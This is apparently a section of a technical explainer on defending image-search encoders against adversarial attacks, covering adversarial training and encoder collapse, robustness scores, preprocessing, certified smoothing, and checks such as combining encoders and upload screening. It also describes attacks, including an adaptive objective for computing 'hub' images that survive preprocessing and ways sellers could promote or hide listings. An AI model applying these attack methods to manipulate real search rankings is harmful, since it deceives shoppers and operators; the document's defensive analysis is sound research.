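### Why direct adversarial training collapses

To defend classifiers, Mądry and colleagues alternated between searching for the perturbation that raises the loss the most and changing the network's weights to lower that loss. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhou and Patel, 2022) counts this among the most effective defences for classification.

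With the triplet loss, the same procedure tends to make the encoder collapse, giving every picture the same embedding. Embeddings of length one can be at most 2 apart, so a perfect attack would put the positive at distance 2 from the query and the negative at distance 0, for a loss of 2.2 with a margin of 0.2. A collapsed encoder has a loss of only 0.2, whatever the attacker does. If attacks keep the loss above 0.2, training can lower it by collapsing the encoder. Schroff and colleagues saw such a collapse without any attacker when they trained on the hardest negatives too early.

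Zhou and colleagues designed two milder versions. One of them, the embedding-shifted triplet, replaces each of the three pictures with an altered copy whose embedding is as far as possible from the original's. Every attack must move an embedding, so an encoder whose embeddings move less should resist all attacks better.

This version doesn't collapse, but it wastes much of the training because the embeddings can move in any direction. In the three-candidate example, suppose the query stays at 0°, A at 10° is the positive and B at 25° is the negative. If the attack moves A to 40° and B to 80°, the loss is max(0, 0.2 + 0.684 − 1.286) = 0, and the encoder learns nothing. The embedding of an altered picture can also land among those of another kind of picture, and training then pushes it in the wrong direction.

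The anti-collapse triplet gives the attack a definite direction. It pulls the positive p and the negative n together by solving

minimise ‖f(p + r₁) − f(n + r₂)‖

where r₁ and r₂ are perturbations within the budget. The encoder then learns to separate the two, using the original query. If the attack brings A and B together at 17.5°, both are 0.304 from the query and the loss is 0.2 + 0.304 − 0.304 = 0.2. A fully successful attack always gives exactly this loss, so the encoder has something to learn. It also gains nothing by collapsing, since a collapsed encoder would have the same loss.

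### What the robustness score measures

Zhou and colleagues introduced the Empirical Robustness Score in 2021 to compare defences. It averages ten scores from nine attacks and runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. All the attacks are white-box and use 32 rounds of PGD. The next table gives the scores on Stanford Online Products with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Score | No defence | Embedding-shifted | Anti-collapse |
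|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an item by altering it | 2 × final rank (%) | 0.2 | 25.0 | 48.2 |
| Lower an item by altering it | 100 − final rank (%) | 0.7 | 56.4 | 89.5 |
| Raise an item through the query | 2 × final rank (%) | 0.4 | 21.2 | 45.4 |
| Lower an item through the query | 100 − final rank (%) | 0.9 | 65.2 | 90.6 |
| Pull the query to another picture | 100 × (1 − cosine reached) | 15.5 | 53.2 | 74.7 |
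| Push the query from its original position | 100 × (1 − half the distance moved) | 15.8 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| The same push | R@1 (%) | 0.0 | 9.6 | 21.2 |
| Bring wrong items nearer and push right ones away | R@1 (%) | 0.0 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| Pull the query to the most similar wrong item | R@1 (%) | 6.3 | 17.3 | 27.8 |
| Push the first result out of the top four | First results kept (%) | 0.0 | 3.8 | 15.3 |
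| **Average** | | **4.0** | **31.7** | **50.8** |

The average score makes the anti-collapse model look safer than a user would find it. The model averages 70 on the first six scores, which depend on distances and on positions in the whole ranking, but only 21 on the last four, which depend on the top of the list. If an attacker lowers an item to 10.5 per cent of the way down the ranking, the model still scores 89.5 points, but in a gallery of 60,000 the item is now in about 6,300th place, where no shopper will see it. The model kept the original first result in the top four in only 15.3 per cent of attacks.

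With promotion, by contrast, an altered item that would have reached the top 0.1 per cent without the defence reaches only the top 24.1 per cent, or about 14,500th place. The test again used random pairs, so it provides little evidence about a listing that already resembles the query.

Most of the anti-collapse model's improvement over the embedding-shifted triplet came from leaving the query unaltered. When Zhou and colleagues made only that change to the embedding-shifted triplet, its robustness rose from 31.7 to 47.2, 3.6 points below the anti-collapse model. Reducing how far embeddings move does not necessarily make a model robust. One variant on clothing pictures reduced the average movement to 0.022, yet an attacker could still bring a query to a cosine of 0.964 with a random target. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the encoder had partly shrunk the whole embedding space, so short movements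 were enough.

The anti-collapse model is more robust than the undefended model, but less accurate in ordinary searches. On unaltered product pictures, its R@1 was 47.5 per cent, compared with 62.9 for the undefended model, so it put a correct item first in about a quarter fewer searches. On the bird pictures, R@1 fell by nearly half, from 53.9 to 27.5.

Whether the defence is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many searches are attacked. Suppose attackers alter a share s of the queries with the push in the table. The undefended model then puts a correct item first in 62.9(1 − s) per cent of all searches, and the anti-collapse model in 47.5(1 − s) + 21.2s per cent. The defended model does better only when s is above 42 per cent, which seems very unlikely in a shop. A copyright service might still accept the lower accuracy on unaltered queries, because a deliberate evasion can harm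 it much more than an accidental miss.

A version that needs less computation trains against single-step attacks instead of PGD. On the product pictures, it reached an R@1 of 53.6 and a robustness of 40.5. Compared with PGD training, it lost about 60 per cent as much accuracy and gained nearly 80 per cent as much robustness. A larger network helped a little. On birds, a ResNet-50 with the anti-collapse defence reached an R@1 of 31.7 and a robustness of 36.2, compared with 27.5 and 33.9 for the ResNet-18.

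The attacks in the score use the defended encoder's own gradient, so they are a reasonable adaptive test of this kind of defence. A stronger white-box attack could still lower the figures. Zhou and colleagues left out transferred, universal and black-box attacks because these are harder to carry out, and they leave to later research whether such attacks still work on a defended encoder.

### Choosing how hard to attack

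Zhou and Patel made the strength of the training attack adjustable. They define the hardness of a triplet as

H = d(q, p) − d(q, n)

which is the triplet loss without its margin and its cut-off at zero. Their method, hardness manipulation, alters all three pictures until H reaches a chosen target, then stops. If the target is the triplet's existing hardness, nothing changes and the training is ordinary. A target of 2, the highest possible value, gives the direct attack that makes encoders collapse. The anti-collapse triplet stops at the point where H is zero.

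One way to choose a target hardness is to use that of another, harder triplet. In semi-hard triplets, the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, but still within the margin. Soft-hard triplets are harder on average. The next table shows some results on bird pictures.

| Triplets used | Target | R@1, no attack | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None (ordinary training) | 53.9 | 3.8 |
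| Random | Semi-hard | 27.0 | 35.1 |
| Random | Soft-hard | Collapse | Collapse |
| Soft-hard | None (ordinary training) | 55.7 | 6.2 |
| Soft-hard | Semi-hard | 38.4 | 29.6 |

A small difference in triplet hardness separated a working encoder from a collapsed one. Before training, semi-hard triplets had an average hardness of −0.126 and soft-hard ones −0.085, although the soft-hard triplets also varied more. For many operators, the last row is a better choice than the second, with R@1 11 points higher and robustness 5.5 points lower.

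Zhou and Patel also let the target rise as training succeeds. With their settings, the rule amounts to

target = −min(0.2, ℓ)

where ℓ is the loss at the previous step. An untrained encoder with a high loss faces a target of −0.2, which is mild. When the loss has fallen to 0.05, the target is −0.05. The encoder therefore meets the stronger attacks only after it has learned to tell the pictures apart.

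Zhou and Patel added a second term to the loss, which requires a picture to be closer to its own altered copy than to another picture of the same class. The ordinary triplet loss ignores the order of items within a class, which an attacker can change, for example by reordering five similar products. They report that the full method was more robust than the anti-collapse triplet, took less time to train, and was more accurate on unaltered pictures.

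*Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* argues that hardness manipulation avoids collapse only by weakening the attack, which also limits the robustness it can produce. The paper's own method perturbs queries and candidates separately and adjusts to how close the encoder is to collapsing. Defences in this line of work still lost about 15 to 26 points of R@1 on unaltered bird and product pictures, according to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*. They also used a ResNet-18 or a smaller network, and none started from a strong pretrained search model.

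### Robust versions of CLIP

A shop today would more likely start from an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, and hardening one of these may reduce accuracy on ordinary searches less. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested hardened versions of CLIP in image similarity search. The attacker altered the query so that the search would miss similar pictures, for example to stop a service from tracing an image to its source. Under attack, mean average precision fell close to zero for ordinary CLIP and for DreamSim, a learned measure of image similarity. The hardened encoders kept much higher precision under attack and lost only a little on unaltered queries. In examples from COCO with an attack budget of 4/255, the best of them still returned pictures with the right content.

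This is the most encouraging result for adversarial training in search, because the encoder is a kind that services actually use. But the result covers only altered queries, so it doesn't show whether these encoders would resist planted hubs.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that robust training will suit modern search systems. They argue that researchers have demonstrated it mostly on tiny images, while search uses large photographs and much larger models. The CLIP results weaken that argument, but the second objection is harder to answer. A search encoder must respond to small differences to tell similar items apart, and an attacker exploits the same sensitivity. An encoder trained to ignore small changes could fail on the nyris gallery of near-identical industrial parts even if it does well on landmarks.

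### Changing the picture before encoding it

Preprocessing needs no new training. The operator compresses, blurs or resizes each picture first, hoping to erase the perturbation. This can work well against an attacker who hasn't planned for it, as shrinking the pictures did against PIRE.

Zhang and colleagues tested six common transformations as a defence against hubs: compression, blur, colour changes, perspective changes, mirroring, and random shifts and rotations. On COCO, these cut R@1 for unaltered pictures by an average of 14.1 per cent across the encoders. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether this means percentage points or a proportion of the original score. A drop of that size would take an encoder that starts at 48.4 per cent, as ImageBind does, to 34.3 per cent on the first reading or 41.6 per cent on the second.

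An adaptive attacker applies the same transformations while he computes the hub, much as Tolias and colleagues did with resizing. He looks for the perturbation r that solves

maximise the average of cos(f(T(x + r)), c)

where T is a transformation drawn at random in each round and c is the average query. With ImageBind, hubs made this way still ranked first for 24.6 per cent of captions, down from 85.1 per cent without the defence. That is about 6,150 of the 25,000 captions, or 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub.

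Preprocessing therefore makes the attack much less effective, but it has a drawback for the operator in every search. The 24.6 per cent came from a simple change to the attack, and a more determined attacker could probably do better.

### A guarantee for the nearest neighbour

Adversarial training and preprocessing can both fail against an attack nobody has tried yet. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) offers a guarantee that holds against every change to the query up to a certain size, including those made by adaptive attacks.

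The method uses randomised smoothing, which DualShield applies to image hashes. Instead of encoding a picture once, the system adds random noise to many copies of it, encodes them all and averages the embeddings. If an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered picture are nearly the same collection, so their averages can't differ much. For embeddings of length one, a change r moves the average embedding by no more than

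2 [ Φ(‖r‖/2σ) − Φ(−‖r‖/2σ) ]

where σ is the strength of the noise and ‖r‖ the size of the change, both measured as for DualShield, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

The rest follows from the margin m, which is the distance from the query to the nearest wrong item minus the distance to the nearest right one. If the query's embedding moves by a distance t, the right item gets at most t farther away and the wrong one at most t closer. The right item therefore stays ahead as long as 2t is less than m. Combining this with the limit above gives the certified radius:

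R = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + m/8)

If A is the only right item in the three-candidate example, m is 0.433 − 0.174 = 0.259 and R is about 0.16σ.

The guarantee covers only very small changes. The margin can't exceed 2, so R can't exceed 1.35σ, and the largest σ that Wu and colleagues tested was 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour picture by 8/255 produces a change of length 12.2, nine times the limit at that σ. Even changing every value by 1/255 would exceed the limit.

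More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the picture, so fewer searches find the right item even when there is no attack. Wu and colleagues reduce this drop in accuracy by training the encoder on noisy pictures, but the trade-off remains.

The averaging is also slow. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and needed about three minutes per picture. The guarantee requires the same averaging for every gallery item, so encoding 20 million items would take a single processor of that kind about 114 years. Using fewer copies makes the average less certain. Even with 100,000 copies, 99 per cent confidence in the result requires subtracting 0.068 from the measured margin, and about 4 per cent of the queries that found a correct item got no certificate.

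The certificate also guarantees only the class of the first result, which may be a different item from before. It does not rule out an attacker replacing the second to tenth results. A list of ten would be guaranteed to keep the same items only if the query's embedding moved by less than half the gap between the tenth and eleventh distances, and to keep its order only if the embedding moved by less than half the smallest gap in the list. Those gaps can be tiny. In the order attack on JD.com, two neighbouring products had scores of 0.5726 and 0.5700. If those were cosines, the distances differ by 0.003, far less than the 0.068 lost to uncertainty in the calculation, so no certificate would be possible. Wu and colleagues leave longer lists to future work.

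Finally, the certificate holds only if the gallery stays the same. A seller who alters his listing or plants a hub changes the distances the system used to calculate the margin.

### Checks outside the encoder

An operator can also design the service so that fooling one encoder isn't enough. No single score measures the robustness of these defences, and whether they help depends on the attacker's goal.

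Averaging the scores of two encoders with different designs could keep hubs from ranking first. Hubs that Zhang and colleagues computed on three encoders almost never ranked first on a fourth with a different design. Suppose a hub has a cosine similarity to the query of 0.39 on the first encoder and 0.05 on the second, while the right picture has 0.31 on both. The averages are 0.22 for the hub and 0.31 for the right picture, so the right picture ranks higher.

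The rule for combining the encoders affects which attacks are easier. If an item must rank well on both, a seller has to fool both to promote his product but can hide a rival's by fooling either one. If ranking well on one is enough, he can promote his product by fooling either one but has to fool both to hide a rival's. A shop worried about spam might choose the first rule, while a service that looks for copies of protected pictures might choose the second.

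The encoders also have to differ in practice. Zhang and colleagues used ImageBind to make a hub for one cluster of captions, and it ranked first for every caption in that cluster on OpenCLIP, a closely related encoder. They point out that most services draw on a small pool of encoders, so an attacker can often guess which ones to include. One public model was enough for Xu and colleagues' "hen" pattern. An attacker who knows both encoders can add their losses together. Zhang and colleagues did this with three encoders to attack an unknown fourth, not a system that combines encoders, so their results don't settle how well such a system would withstand an adaptive attack. Adding a second encoder also roughly doubles the computing and storage required.

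**Reranking by other evidence.** A second ranking step can compare titles, categories, prices or the seller's record. A picture of a lamp that ranks first in a search for shoes would then drop, however close its embedding is. Reranking can't restore an item missing from the candidate pool unless the service also fills the pool by other means, such as a text search. The evidence must be outside the attacker's control. Attackers write their own titles and set their own prices, and planted captions alone misled AI models in Edemacu and Shokri's tests. Sales and returns are harder to fake, but relying on them puts honest new sellers at a disadvantage. Mercari's price and category filters are evidence that such steps are practical at scale, but Yada and colleagues built them to improve recommendations, and their live test did not include an attacker.

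**Upload checks.** The service can encode each uploaded picture twice, once as it is and once after mild compression or blurring. An ordinary photograph should keep roughly the same embedding, while a fragile perturbation may lose its effect, shifting the embedding and revealing the manipulation. The check runs once per upload and leaves searches unchanged, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that preprocessing causes. But the hubs that survived preprocessing are also the most likely to pass this check, because the attacker computed them to keep their position after such changes. If a marketplace received ten million pictures a day and the check wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would also have to review 10,000 legitimate pictures a day. The check would also miss the edited photographs in *Vis-Poison*, which contain no fragile pattern.

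A provenance record is a digitally signed note attached to an image file, listing who made the picture, when, and with which edits. It can help a journalist whose reverse image search finds nothing, because the date in the record doesn't depend on an embedding. An attacker can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and while many honest pictures have no record, a missing one proves little. A valid signature doesn't make a picture safe to rank, since a seller can sign a photograph he has altered himself. But the signature ties the file to whoever signed it, so an operator who finds one planted picture can look for others from the same signer.
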